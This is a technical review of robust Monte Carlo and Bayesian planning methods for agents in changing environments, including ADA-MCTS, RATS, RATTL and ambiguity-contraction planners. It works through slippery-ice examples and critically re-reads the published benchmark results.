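This helps immediately after an abrupt change. When a thaw has cut the value of an immediate crossing to 1, RATS still estimates it at 7 from its old snapshot, while ADA-MCTS estimates it at −20. The ADA-MCTS estimate is less accurate, but it leads the robot to take the long path, which is the better choice.

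The drawback is that the search, like any minimum over outcomes, ignores probabilities. It rates a short path with a 1% chance of a fall and one with a 50% chance as equally bad, so if every route has some risk, the robot may have no basis for choosing the safer one.

A planner can also limit how far the adversary may depart from the model. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) does this in a tree search. Its ambiguity set contains every distribution within a distance ρ of the estimated one, using a measure such as total variation. It limits changes to the rewards in the same way.

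With only two outcomes, the total variation distance is the difference between the slip rates. If the estimate is 0.1 and ρ is 0.02, the adversary can raise the slip rate to 0.12, and the short path is worth 6.4. If the estimate is 0.001, the adversary can raise it to 0.021, and the path is worth about 9.4. The robot would take the short path in both cases, whereas the pessimistic mode of ADA-MCTS rejects it each time.

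Dam and colleagues prove that the error in their value estimate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of simulated runs. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search has the same rate, so a limited adversary doesn't have to slow the search down much. However, someone has to choose ρ, and there is little to base the choice on after a change of unknown size. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the worst and relying on the switch to end the pessimism.

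Even this worst case can miss a danger, because the pseudocode takes it from the old model. Suppose the thaw opens a second hole where the ice used to be solid. The old model gives no probability to a fall there, so a supposedly pessimistic search could still send the robot straight across. This problem doesn't arise in Luo and colleagues' tests, where the change affects how often the agent slips but adds no new places for it to end up.

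The definition of "reachable" also needs a cut-off or a list of possible successors. The network outputs a mean and a variance, and a bell curve with those values gives every possible position at least a tiny probability. Without either, the worst reachable state would be the worst state anywhere on the pond.

### A test relative to the old model

ADA-MCTS's relative rule makes sense if some transitions are harder to learn than others. Suppose the old model's epistemic variance for one transition was still 0.03 after long training. If the agent switched only when the new model's variance fell below a fixed threshold of 0.02, it might never trust the new model there. Under the relative rule, it switches once the new model's variance is at most 0.05, which is 0.02 above the old model's.

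The relative rule works badly where the old model was also uncertain. If the robot never visited the far corner of the pond, both models might have a variance of 0.5 there. The variance has not risen, so the epistemic condition holds, and the search uses nominal transitions from a model with no data on that corner. Luo and colleagues want the agent to be cautious in unfamiliar regions, but this rule detects only increases in variance. Adding an absolute upper limit on the variance would fix this.

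The standard can also loosen over time, because the algorithm always compares the new model with the one immediately before it. If the old variance is 0.002, the agent may switch at 0.022. If the environment changes again at that point, the next model may pass at 0.042, and the one after that at 0.062. Several changes in quick succession could leave the agent using nominal transitions when it knows very little about the environment.

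A more immediate problem is that the agent may not start out risk-averse. Luo and colleagues state that it relies on risk-averse search at first, but the pseudocode doesn't require this. The new model has the old model's weights, so the two differ only in w. If the fresh w has little effect, δ_E is close to zero, and the search can use nominal transitions before the robot has taken a step on the new ice. Even if w tripled the variance from 0.002 to 0.006, the increase would be far less than the threshold allows.

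The agent is therefore cautious at first only if the fresh w raises the epistemic variance by more than 0.02 or raises the average predicted noise. In the conference version of the paper, Luo and colleagues mention that one could inject noise into the model after detecting a change, to prevent "overconfidence". That might solve the problem, but their pseudocode doesn't include it. A simpler safeguard would be to require pessimistic planning until the algorithm has tuned the new model at least once.

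The robot also needs a way to learn about places it avoids because it plans pessimistically. ADA-MCTS doesn't reward it for gathering information, so its data come from wherever the cautious plan leads. The latent parameters can help if the network has learned that one w describes the whole pond. Data from the long path then also show how slippery the ice is beside the hole, and the variance there can fall without a visit. This generalisation is useful when the thaw is even, but if the ice is thinner beside the hole, the robot could trust the short path too soon.

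### A zero threshold for noise

The aleatoric threshold, ε_A, has a larger effect than the formula suggests. With ε_A = 0, the search can use nominal transitions only if the new model's average predicted noise is no higher than the old model's. In an environment that has become noisier, an accurate model will fail this test.

The pseudocode supports this reading. It requires both conditions to hold, and it calculates δ_A for the whole set S′, so a positive value blocks nominal transitions for every state and action. No later step raises the threshold, and the new model is compared with the old one until the next change. More data make the new model more accurate, which here only makes it more certain to fail. Since the pessimistic mode draws its transitions from the old model, nothing the robot learns about the new ice affects its plans.

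Suppose the slip rate rises from 0.1 to 0.12 all over the pond. If the network predicts whether the robot slips, coded as 0 or 1, the noise is p(1 − p), which rises from 0.09 to about 0.106. The short path is worth 6.4, still 0.4 more per crossing than the long one. After 100,000 steps on the new ice, the robot may know the slip rate almost exactly, but δ_A is about 0.016, so it keeps taking the long path. If the slip rate had fallen to 0.08, the noise would have fallen too, and the robot could have switched.

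In two of the test environments, both grids, the agent moves as intended with probability p and otherwise slips sideways. Away from the walls, the total variance of one move is 1 − p², which is 0.51 at the original p of 0.7, 0.75 at p = 0.5, and 0.36 at p = 0.8. With an accurate model, the agent should therefore stay pessimistic whenever p drops below 0.7. This fits Luo and colleagues' remark that ADA-MCTS began to outperform a purely risk-averse search on these grids as the environment became closer to deterministic.

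One stated reason for staying cautious when noise is high is that the agent then has difficulty computing stable estimates of its expected reward. But more simulation can solve that problem. With a slip rate of 0.12, the outcome of a short crossing has a standard deviation of about 9.7, so 10,000 simulated crossings would estimate its value with a standard error of about 0.1, which is accurate enough to distinguish 6.4 from 6. The rule makes more sense if the designer wants the agent to avoid noisy outcomes even when it knows the odds, but that is a preference about risk, and learning is no reason to change it.

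A threshold of exactly zero is also unreliable when the noise hasn't changed. The true δ_A is then zero, so errors in the two models determine the sign of the estimate. A tiny positive error keeps the whole search pessimistic, and the next tuning may reverse the sign. Setting ε_A to 0.02 would allow for small errors and also let the robot switch when the slip rate is 0.12, but it wouldn't help in an environment that had become much noisier.

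Averaging over the set can also obscure a large increase in noise at a dangerous step. Suppose S′ contains 100 state–action pairs, and the noise falls by 0.02 for 99 of them but rises by 0.5 for the step beside the hole. The average falls by about 0.015, so the aleatoric condition holds everywhere, including beside the hole. If the noise instead stayed the same for 99 pairs and rose by 0.01 for one harmless step, the average would rise by 0.0001, and the search would stay pessimistic across the whole pond.

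## What the tests of Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search found

Luo and colleagues tested ADA-MCTS on three small grids where the agent must cross slippery ground to reach a goal. Frozen Lake is a four-by-four map with holes, and falling into one carries a penalty and ends the run. In Cliff Walking, the agent must avoid falling off a cliff, and each step carries a small penalty, so the agent has to weigh a short route along the edge against a longer, safer one. The third grid is the bridge from the RATS experiment with an extra hole. At first, the agent moves as intended with probability p = 0.7. Luo and colleagues then changed p to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 or 1, and ADA-MCTS had to learn the new dynamics from experience.

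The tests compared Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and with RATS. Both rivals ran with the true new dynamics and, separately, with the estimated model from before the change. RATS also ran with the true old dynamics. The Monte Carlo searches used 30,000 iterations per decision. RATS searched only three levels deep because deeper searches took hours per decision. In the original bridge experiment, RATS had searched six levels deep and needed no heuristic, so the newer tests may understate what it can do.

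These are some of the average discounted rewards:

| Grid and new p | ADA-MCTS | Ordinary search, old model | RATS, old model | Ordinary search, true dynamics | RATS, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, 0.4 | 0.778 | −0.518 | 0.630 | 0.629 | 0.650 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.9 | 0.883 | 0.561 | 0.622 | 0.564 | 0.614 |
| Cliff Walking, 1 | 0.694 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.951 | 0.750 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.642 | −0.707 | −0.684 | −0.697 | −0.660 |
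| Bridge, 1 | 0.183 | 0.729 | 0.000 | 0.729 | 0.000 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | 0.426 | −0.892 | 0.225 | −0.882 | 0.401 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.6 | 0.474 | −0.302 | 0.500 | −0.497 | 0.370 |
| Frozen Lake, 1 | 0.782 | 0.988 | 0.000 | 0.988 | 0.889 |

### The comparison with fully informed rivals

Luo and colleagues write that ADA-MCTS beat RATS in all but one experiment, even when RATS had the true dynamics. Their table shows two exceptions, Cliff Walking and Frozen Lake at p = 1. The reported error ranges overlap in five of the other sixteen settings, four on Frozen Lake and one on the bridge. ADA-MCTS therefore won clearly in eleven of eighteen settings, which is still a good result because it had to learn the dynamics that RATS was given.

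However, having the true dynamics helps RATS less than it might seem, because RATS still guards against further drift even though p stays fixed after the change.

On Cliff Walking, ADA-MCTS beat ordinary search with the true dynamics by between 0.15 and 0.49 at every value of p below 1. Ordinary search should be harder to beat, because with enough simulation it approaches the best possible average return. But it scored 0.629 at p = 0.4 and only 0.332 at p = 0.5, where the ground is less slippery. Evidently, either the search was far from its best or there were too few runs to measure it well, so part of ADA-MCTS's lead probably reflects a weak baseline.

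Among the agents that were not given the true new dynamics, ADA-MCTS scored highest or tied for highest in twelve of the eighteen settings. Three of the six exceptions are the deterministic settings.

### When the ground stops being slippery

At p = 1, ordinary search with the old model beat ADA-MCTS on all three grids, by 0.25 on Cliff Walking, 0.21 on Frozen Lake and 0.55 on the bridge. The old model still wrongly predicted slips, but searching with it led the agent towards the goal. Caution didn't help because the agent never slipped.

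The same trust in the old model badly hurt performance when the ground became more slippery. At p = 0.4, ADA-MCTS scored about 1.3 more than ordinary search on both Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking. On the bridge its advantage was only 0.07. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the bridge having no safe route, which leaves a cautious agent with no better option.

RATS with the old model scored zero on every grid at p = 1. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its aversion to risk. Plausibly, it relied on slips to move safely. On slippery ground, an agent next to a hole can avoid falling in by pushing against the edge of the map until a sideways slip carries it forward. Once the slipping stops, an agent that does this never moves. The Frozen Lake scores for RATS with the true old dynamics fit this explanation, falling from 0.514 at p = 0.8 to 0.169 at 0.9 and zero at 1, as slips became rarer.

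It is unclear how the agent slips on the bridge. According to the paper, it slips backwards with probability 1 − p. But the holes on the published map lie on both sides of the path to the goal, so an agent that slipped only backwards could walk along the path without falling in. Yet ordinary search with the true dynamics scored only 0.245 at p = 0.9. Sideways slips, as in the original bridge, would explain the scores better.

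### The ablation and the decision times

Luo and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of ADA-MCTS to find out which ones matter. They compared the full algorithm with ordinary search and with a purely risk-averse search that always uses worst-case transitions. Both of these simpler methods kept the old model. On Frozen Lake and Cliff Walking, ADA-MCTS and the risk-averse search both did much better than ordinary search when the ground was very slippery. ADA-MCTS did better than the risk-averse search only as the grids became closer to deterministic. On the bridge, the three methods scored about the same except at p = 1.

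The zero threshold for noise would produce this pattern, since it tends to keep the search pessimistic when p falls below 0.7. ADA-MCTS's largest gains over ordinary search all come from those settings, so these gains are mostly evidence for planning pessimistically after a change for the worse. The evidence for switching comes from the settings above 0.7, where the gains are smaller, and at p = 1 ADA-MCTS does worse than ordinary search.

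The ablation also lacks two useful variants. One would learn the new model and plan on its nominal transitions from the start, which would separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of waiting. The other would keep the epistemic test and drop the aleatoric one. The tests kept the thresholds fixed, so they don't measure how sensitive the agent is to them. Average scores also don't measure how often the search used each kind of transition.

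ADA-MCTS was considerably faster than RATS. In the conference version, Luo and colleagues give the average time for one decision on a computer with an Intel i9-13980HX processor:

| Grid | ADA-MCTS | RATS |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 6.66 s | 23.66 s |
| Cliff Walking | 6.33 s | 20.12 s |
| Bridge | 3.73 s | 24.65 s |

They describe this as 75% faster, meaning ADA-MCTS took about a quarter of the time. The ratio depends on the number of iterations and how deep RATS searches. Four to seven seconds per move is also slow for a grid of sixteen squares.

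### A second test in NS-Gym

Keplinger and colleagues later ran ADA-MCTS as one of six methods in the NS-Gym benchmark. All four designers of ADA-MCTS, including Luo, also worked on NS-Gym, so this is not an independent replication. However, they had no obvious reason to make their own method look bad.

In the main experiment, p changes once, after the agent's first decision, to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The rivals include AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a neural network trained before the change. The scores below are average undiscounted rewards for agents that did not receive the new dynamics:

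| Grid and new p | ADA-MCTS | RATS | Ordinary search | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.4 | −1,503 | −778 | −1,594 | −544 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.6 | −1,020 | −315 | −1,217 | 7 |
| Cliff Walking, 0.8 | −524 | −232 | −774 | 64 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.54 | −0.98 | −0.58 | −0.26 |
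| Bridge, 0.6 | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.18 | 0.58 |
| Bridge, 0.8 | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Each run on this version of Frozen Lake scores 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the success rate. ADA-MCTS came first at p = 0.4, but its lead over RATS was only about one standard error. As the lake became less slippery and the task easier, RATS improved and ADA-MCTS got worse. At p = 0.8, ADA-MCTS reached the goal in about half of its runs, while a plain neural-network policy trained before the change and never updated reached it in 91%.

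The Cliff Walking scores are so low because a fall loses 100 points and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. Each ordinary step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the episode stops after 200 steps. At p = 0.4, ADA-MCTS must have fallen at least 13 times per episode on average. RATS did better, but its score of −232 at p = 0.8 may come largely from staying away from the cliff without reaching the goal, since an agent that stood still for a whole episode would score −200. AlphaZero could only have scored 64 by reaching the goal in most episodes.

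Keplinger and colleagues also let p fall gradually during an episode, a kind of change ADA-MCTS was not designed for. On Frozen Lake, ADA-MCTS scored 0.59, second to RATS at 0.71, and every other method scored 0.27 or below. On Cliff Walking, ADA-MCTS had the lowest score of the methods that lacked the new dynamics.

### Why the two studies disagree

ADA-MCTS ran 30,000 iterations per decision in 2024, but in NS-Gym it ran only 100 on Frozen Lake and 3,000 on the other two grids. AlphaZero ran 300 on Frozen Lake, guided by a trained network. The small search budget might explain why ADA-MCTS got worse as the lake became easier. At p = 0.8 the noise falls, so the agent can switch to nominal transitions, and its score of 0.49 is close to the 0.53 of ordinary search. With so few simulations, switching may have replaced a crude but safe plan with a poor estimate of the average.

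Discounting also lowers the scores of slow agents. An agent that waits for helpful slips and reaches the goal on the sixtieth step scores about 0.55 with a discount factor of 0.99, but 1 without discounting. RATS scored about 0.4 to 0.5 on Frozen Lake at p = 0.8 in the first study and 0.97 in the second, and much of that difference could come from scoring the same slow, safe behaviour with and without discounting. The first study also penalised falls into holes, whereas NS-Gym penalises them no more than running out of time.

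On Cliff Walking, the starting point may be the most important difference. Luo and colleagues began at p = 0.7, so the old model already included slips. In NS-Gym, the ground is deterministic until the change. ADA-MCTS takes its worst-case transitions from the old model, and if that model came from deterministic ground, it gives each action only one possible result. The worst case is then the same as the intended move, and the "pessimistic" search plans a path along the cliff edge as if the agent could not slip. The increase in noise would keep the search in this mode even after it had learned a good new model. This would explain why ADA-MCTS scores closer to ordinary search than to RATS, if the benchmark code follows the published algorithm.

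ADA-MCTS may also have had little opportunity to learn. Keplinger and colleagues label these results "without notification", so it is unclear whether ADA-MCTS received the change signal it relies on. It also tunes its model only between episodes, so if the benchmark started each episode with a fresh agent, the new model would never have improved.

### Which findings hold up

In both studies, ADA-MCTS and RATS did far better than ordinary search on Frozen Lake at p = 0.4, which supports caution on very slippery ice. Both studies' bridge results also show that RATS can be too cautious. At p = 0.8, ADA-MCTS beat it by 0.13 in the first study and 0.47 in the second. RATS averaged almost exactly zero in the second study, as it would if it rarely fell and rarely reached the goal.

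Whether ADA-MCTS outperforms RATS depends on the grid, the search budget and how much the score penalises delay. Its strong results on Cliff Walking did not carry over.

Frozen Lake is a poor test of learning, because even perfect knowledge of the new dynamics made little difference to RATS there. Keplinger and colleagues also ran RATS with the true new dynamics, and its success rates were 0.61, 0.86 and 0.97, compared with 0.60, 0.88 and 0.97 without them. The bridge is more informative, since the true dynamics raised RATS's score at p = 0.4 from −0.98 to 0.34.

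All of these tests use small grids in which one or two numbers describe how slippery the ground is. The main NS-Gym comparison also includes CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the state varies continuously, but Keplinger and colleagues list ADA-MCTS and RATS as not applicable to it. Neither study included a test resembling ambulance dispatch, the problem that motivated the method. Keplinger and colleagues are still developing the benchmark. They released version 1.1.0 in November 2026 and keep a leaderboard where other researchers can compare new methods.

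## Shrinking the set of plausible models as evidence comes in

ADA-MCTS switches abruptly from worst-case to nominal transitions. A robust planner can become less cautious without such a switch by always planning for the worst case over an ambiguity set that shrinks as evidence comes in.

Two recent planners work this way, starting from a short list of candidate models written in advance and using Bayes' rule to work out which one is right. They differ in how they turn a belief over the list into an ambiguity set.

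### A ball that shrinks with the entropy of the belief

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) presents a framework called RATTL (Risk-Adversarial Total-Reward Learning). The environment has a fixed, hidden type z, and the agent knows the transition table for every possible type. On the pond, the types might be firm ice with a slip rate of 0.05 and thawing ice with a slip rate of 0.3. The agent keeps a belief b(z) over the types and updates it after each move.

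Averaging the tables with these probabilities gives the nominal table P̄_b. If the robot gives firm ice a probability of 0.8, the nominal slip rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1. The ambiguity set contains every distribution Q over next states that is close enough to the nominal one:

W₁( Q, P̄_b(· | s, a) ) ≤ β H(b), with H(b) = −Σ b(z) ln b(z)

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance that RATS also uses, and β is a constant that the designer chooses. H(b) is the entropy of the belief, which is zero when the agent is certain of the type and highest when all types are equally likely. With two types, it is 0.69 for an even belief, 0.50 at 80% confidence and 0.06 at 99%. RATS widens its set as it looks further ahead, whereas RATTL narrows its set as the agent identifies the type. RATTL's set can widen again if an observation makes the agent less sure.

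The Bellman update takes the minimum over this set:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + min over Q in the set of Σ Q(s′) V(s′, b′) ]

Here b′ is the belief after the agent has seen s′, so the planner accounts for changes in the ambiguity set during the run. There is no discount factor because RATTL assumes that every run ends.

When the set is not too large, the minimum equals the nominal average minus βH(b) times the steepest drop in value per unit of distance. On the pond, the value drops by 30 over the 4 metres between the bank and the hole, or 7.5 per metre. With β = 0.4 and 80% confidence in firm ice, the radius βH(b) is 0.2 metres, so the short path's value falls by 1.5, from 7 to 5.5.

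If a step has only two possible outcomes, this worst case is exactly a CVaR. Let q be the nominal probability of the bad outcome, D the distance between the two outcomes and ε the radius. The adversary can raise q to q + ε/D, and Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the resulting value is the CVaR at level

θ = q / (q + ε/D)

In the pond example, the slip rate rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and θ is two thirds. The worst two thirds of crossings include all the slips. Slips make up 15% of that group, and the group's average is again 5.5. As the entropy falls to zero, θ rises to 1 and the CVaR becomes the ordinary average. With three or more outcomes, the identity no longer holds, because the adversary may prefer a nearby bad state to a distant worse one.

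### What the bounds and the convergence theorem guarantee

Ganguly and Křetínský prove that RATTL's value always lies between two others:

V_floor(s, b) ≤ V(s, b) ≤ Σ b(z) V_informed(s, z)

RATTL's value is at least that of a planner whose radius stays at its maximum, β times the logarithm of the number of types, because a larger set can only lower the minimum. It is at most the average value the agent could get if it knew the type. The nominal table is always in the set, so the robust value cannot exceed the ordinary expected value, and knowing the type can only raise that expected value.

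The companion paper *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) calculates the bounds for a five-state corridor where the agent may slip in a storm. The gap between RATTL's value and the ceiling is 8.4 when the agent thinks calm and stormy weather are equally likely, and 4.4 when it is 95% sure the weather is calm. The gap disappears once the agent is certain.

They call the result a "Safety Sandwich", but it bounds the values the planner computes, not the returns the agent will receive. The true table is often outside the ball. For example, at 80% confidence in firm ice, the adversary can raise the slip rate only to 0.15, but thawing ice has a rate of 0.3. If the ice is thawing, the short path is worth 1, well below the computed worst case of 5.5. Ganguly and Křetínský acknowledge that the bounds do not guarantee behaviour at run time.

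The convergence theorem says that RATTL's value approaches the best value for the true type, with probability 1, under three main conditions:

- Every run must end, whatever the agent and the adversary do.
- For any two types, some action in some state must have different outcome probabilities.
- The agent must keep taking such distinguishing actions, infinitely often for each pair of types.

The last condition makes sense only if the agent faces the same type over many runs, since each run ends. It is also hard for a cautious agent to meet, because the agent may avoid the actions that would tell the types apart. If every distinguishing observation also carries at least a minimum amount of information, the gap after t steps is at most of order (log t)/t.

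### Catastrophes with zero nominal probability

The most common alternative to the Wasserstein distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of each outcome without regard to distance:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(s) ln( Q(s) / P(s) )

If the nominal model P gives a state zero probability, any Q that gives it positive probability has infinite KL divergence from P. No ball of finite radius contains such a Q, so the adversary can never send the agent to that state. In the earlier example of a thaw that opens a second hole, a robust planner with a KL ball would ignore the new hole however large the ball was.

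Ganguly and Křetínský illustrate this with a step near a cliff, where the nominal value is 57.5 and the nominal probability of a fall is zero. With a radius of 0.25, the worst-case value is −3.4 for a KL ball and −345 for a Wasserstein ball, where the probability of a fall rises to 0.40. Their figures show that a total variation ball also allows a fall, with a probability of 0.25 and a worst-case value of −217.5, although they write that only the Wasserstein adversary reaches the catastrophe. The three balls are hard to compare at a single radius because their units are different.

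RATTL's protection against such disasters is also temporary, because its radius shrinks to zero as the belief becomes certain. With two types and β = 1, the radius is about 0.001 at 99.99% confidence, so the adversary can give a disaster one unit away a probability of at most about one in a thousand.

The updated belief is also undefined if the adversary moves the agent to a state that no type can produce, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. This is harmless when the run ends in that state, as it does after a fall, because the belief is no longer needed.

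### Crawl or sprint

In the main worked example in Ganguly and Křetínský's paper, an agent can cross a bridge by sprinting or crawling. Sprinting costs 1 and gets the agent to the goal if the type is benign, but the agent falls if the type is adversarial. Crawling costs 20 and reaches the goal under both types. The goal is worth 100, a fall is worth −1,000, the distance between them is 1, and β is 1.

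Let α be the agent's belief that the type is benign. Without any robustness term, sprinting is worth −1 + 100α − 1,000(1 − α) = 1,100α − 1,001, and crawling is worth 80. RATTL's adversary can move a probability of up to H(α) from the goal to the fall, and each unit of probability it moves lowers the value by 1,100:

sprint: 1,100(α − H(α)) − 1,001

crawl: 80 − 1,100 H(α)

The first formula holds while α is greater than H(α). Below that point, the adversary can make a fall certain, and sprinting is worth −1,001. Setting the two values equal cancels the entropy terms and leaves 1,100α = 1,081, so the agent starts to sprint when α reaches 1,081/1,100, or about 0.983. The planner without robustness starts to sprint at the same α, because it solves 1,100α − 1,001 = 80.

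| Belief in benign type | RATTL: sprint | RATTL: crawl | No robustness: sprint | No robustness: crawl | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1,001 | −682 | −451 | 80 | Crawl |
| 0.85 | −531 | −385 | −66 | 80 | Crawl |
| 0.983 | −16 | −16 | 80 | 80 | Either |
| 0.99 | 26 | 18 | 88 | 80 | Sprint |

Robustness therefore changes the computed values in this example but never the choice. Ganguly and Křetínský point out that the belief at which the agent switches doesn't depend on β, so it stays the same when β is zero and there is no robustness. The agent waits for 98% confidence because the penalty for a fall is so large, and an ordinary expected value already accounts for that penalty.

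The terms cancel because the adversary can push a crawling agent off the bridge, although a crawling agent never falls off under either type. The terms also cancel on the pond. At 80% confidence in firm ice, the deduction of 1.5 applies to both paths, so the short path's value drops from 7 to 5.5 and the long path's from 6 to 4.5, and the robot still takes the short path.

A KL ball would leave the value of crawling at 80, since a fall has zero nominal probability there. At α = 0.99, a KL ball with the same numerical radius of 0.056 would let the adversary raise the sprinter's chance of falling from 0.01 to about 0.058, which makes sprinting worth about 35. The agent would therefore keep crawling. Because the Wasserstein ball includes models in which nominally impossible disasters can happen, it can penalise a safe action as heavily as a risky one. It favours the safe action only if that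 action leaves the agent further from danger. If the long path ended 40 metres from the hole, its value would fall only to 5.85, and the robot would take it.

The bridge figures come from formulas rather than from an agent that learned. If belief in the benign type started at even odds, six observations in a row that were each twice as likely under that type would raise it to 64/65, just above the threshold. The agent would have to get those observations from something other than crawling, which has the same result under both types.

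In the companion paper, Ganguly and Křetínský also simulated 4,000 flights by a drone that has to cross a canyon in uncertain wind. Their planner was about as safe as one that stayed maximally cautious, and it collected more reward. It performed almost the same as a planner that maximised expected reward under the belief. They explain that maximising expected reward already leads to caution when the belief is well calibrated. They expect robustness to help more when the belief is wrong, but they didn't test this.

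### Deleting the threats that no longer fit

An ambiguity set can also consist of the candidate models themselves. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025, revised 2026) uses this approach for uncrewed surveillance aircraft. The aircraft moves between the nodes of a map. At each node it chooses a sensing action, receives an observation and risks detection by an enemy. Each node has one of a few threat types, such as a radar that is always on or one that operates intermittently.

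The aircraft keeps a separate belief and a separate set of plausible types for every node. All types are in the set at first. After each observation, it updates the belief for that node by Bayes' rule and then applies a pruning rule:

- If the most probable type has a probability of at least ρ_lock, the set is reduced to that type.
- Otherwise, the aircraft deletes every type with a probability below ε_prune.

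The planner periodically replans for the worst of the remaining types. It has no separate pessimistic mode to leave, but someone still has to choose ρ_lock and ε_prune, which determine how quickly it becomes less cautious.

On the pond, the candidates might be slip rates of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, all equally likely at first, with ρ_lock = 0.95 and ε_prune = 0.05. After ten practice crossings with one slip, their probabilities are 0.25, 0.57 and 0.18. The robot can't delete any of the rates, so it values the short path at 1 and takes the long one. After 30 crossings with three slips, the probabilities are 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03. The robot deletes the highest rate. This raises the value of the short path from 1 to 7, so the robot takes it.

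A planner that averaged over the belief would have valued the short path at about 6.5 after the first ten crossings and taken it then. Pruning therefore changes the robot's choice, unlike the robustness term in the bridge example. The timing depends on the threshold, and with ε_prune = 0.02 the robot would still be taking the long path after 30 crossings.

Choi and Li prove a bound on how far the robust values can be from those of a nominal planner, which assumes that the most probable type is the true one:

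largest difference in value ≤ (Δ_r + γ M Δ_P) / (1 − γ)

Δ_r and Δ_P are the largest differences in reward and in transition probabilities between the most probable type and any other type still in the set, and M is an upper limit on the size of the values. With the discount factor of 0.98 from the first experiment, a difference of 0.1 in the rewards allows a difference of 5 in the values, so the bound is loose until the remaining types are very similar.

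If every set shrinks to the true type, the two planners eventually agree exactly. The map and the list of types are finite, so after some finite time every set has a single member. The worst case over one model is that model's prediction, so the planners compute identical values from then on. Their policies are also identical if each state has a unique best action.

The result assumes that the sets shrink to the truth, but the pruning rule alone doesn't ensure this. A run of misleading observations could remove the true type, and the rule would readmit it only if its probability later rose to ρ_lock. Choi and Li also show that the aircraft's expected return is at least as high as the robust value as long as every true type is still in its set. RATTL's ball doesn't guarantee this, because it can exclude the true table even when the agent gives the true type a substantial probability.

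### The surveillance experiments

Choi and Li compared their adaptive planner with the nominal planner and with a static robust planner that never deletes a type. In the first experiment, on a map of 12 nodes with three threat types, the adaptive planner collected about as much information as the nominal one but had 84% fewer exposures. The second experiment used less regular noise and averaged 100 runs of 3,000 steps. The third used 13 networks of different shapes and sizes, with ten runs of 8,000 steps on each. Some of the averages are below.

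| Network | Measure | Adaptive | Nominal | Static robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-node grid, irregular noise | Exposures | 77 | 109 | 88 |
| | Total reward | 4,417 | −154 | −1,998 |
| 12-node grid | Exposures | 103 | 442 | 365 |
| | Total reward | 44,346 | −10,735 | −13,145 |
| 36-node grid | Exposures | 152 | 862 | 366 |
| | Total reward | 185,971 | 85,872 | 134,456 |
| 40 nodes in clusters | Exposures | 137 | 931 | 366 |
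| | Total reward | 218,087 | 113,904 | 172,228 |

The adaptive planner earned the highest total reward on every network. Rewards are higher on large networks partly because the aircraft earns a bonus for visiting nodes it hasn't seen recently, so totals are comparable only within a network.

The static planner was the most cautious of the three by design, but it was exposed more often than the adaptive planner, which used what it learned about the threats. In the first experiment, the static planner always chose the same sensing action, the one with the best worst case over all three threat types. An aircraft that knows which threat it faces at a node can choose an action that suits that threat, which may be both safer and more informative.

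The nominal planner's poor performance is harder to explain. It updates its beliefs by the same rule as the adaptive planner, so the two should behave alike once both have identified the threats. Its exposure counts suggest that it often settled on the wrong type. Perhaps the action that looked best for that type gave observations that couldn't correct the mistake.

The nominal planner is also a weak baseline, since it treats the most probable type as certain. On Ganguly and Křetínský's bridge, it would sprint as soon as α rose above 0.5, whereas a planner that averaged over the belief would wait until α reached 0.983. Choi and Li didn't test a planner that averages, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from planning for the worst remaining type and how much from accounting for uncertainty at all.

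In these tests, the threat types change the observations and the risk of exposure, and therefore the rewards, but not where the aircraft goes when it moves. So the experiments support pruning for uncertain rewards but provide little evidence about uncertain transitions. Learning was also slow on large maps because an observation at one node gives no information about the others. The number of steps needed to reduce every set to one type grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, up to about 5,200.

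### When the true model is not on the list

Both planners assume that one of the candidate models is correct. If none is, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them, and the agent can become certain of a wrong model.

Suppose the candidate slip rates are again 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3, but the true rate is 0.15. The short path is worth 5.5, so the robot should take the long one. After 200 practice crossings with 30 slips, the robot assigns a probability above 0.9999 to the rate of 0.1. Choi and Li's rule deletes the other two rates, and the entropy of the belief falls to about 0.0006, so RATTL's ball has almost no radius. Both planners value the short path at about 7 and take it, losing 0.5 per crossing. More data of the same kind won't correct this error, because it will only raise the probability assigned to 0.1.

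Comparing the predicted number of slips with the actual number would reveal the problem. A slip rate of 0.1 predicts about 20 slips in 200 crossings, not 30, and after 1,000 crossings with 150 slips the discrepancy would be more than five standard deviations. Neither planner includes such a check. Both measure uncertainty by comparing the candidates with one another, so they don't detect that all of the candidates fit badly.

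*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025) analyses this situation for Thompson sampling, which draws one candidate at random from the belief and acts as if it were true. When the finite list lacks the true model, the belief concentrates exponentially fast on the candidates closest to the truth in KL divergence. If several are equally close, the belief can cycle among them forever. On the pond, the candidate rates 0.1 and 0.3 would be equally close if the true slip rate were about 0.186. A robot using Choi and Li's rule might then settle on one rate, later switch to the other, and keep changing paths. In the paper's simulations, Thompson sampling could still choose actions well despite the wrong model. A wrong model does little harm if it leads to the right action, as a candidate rate of 0.1 would if the true rate were 0.12.

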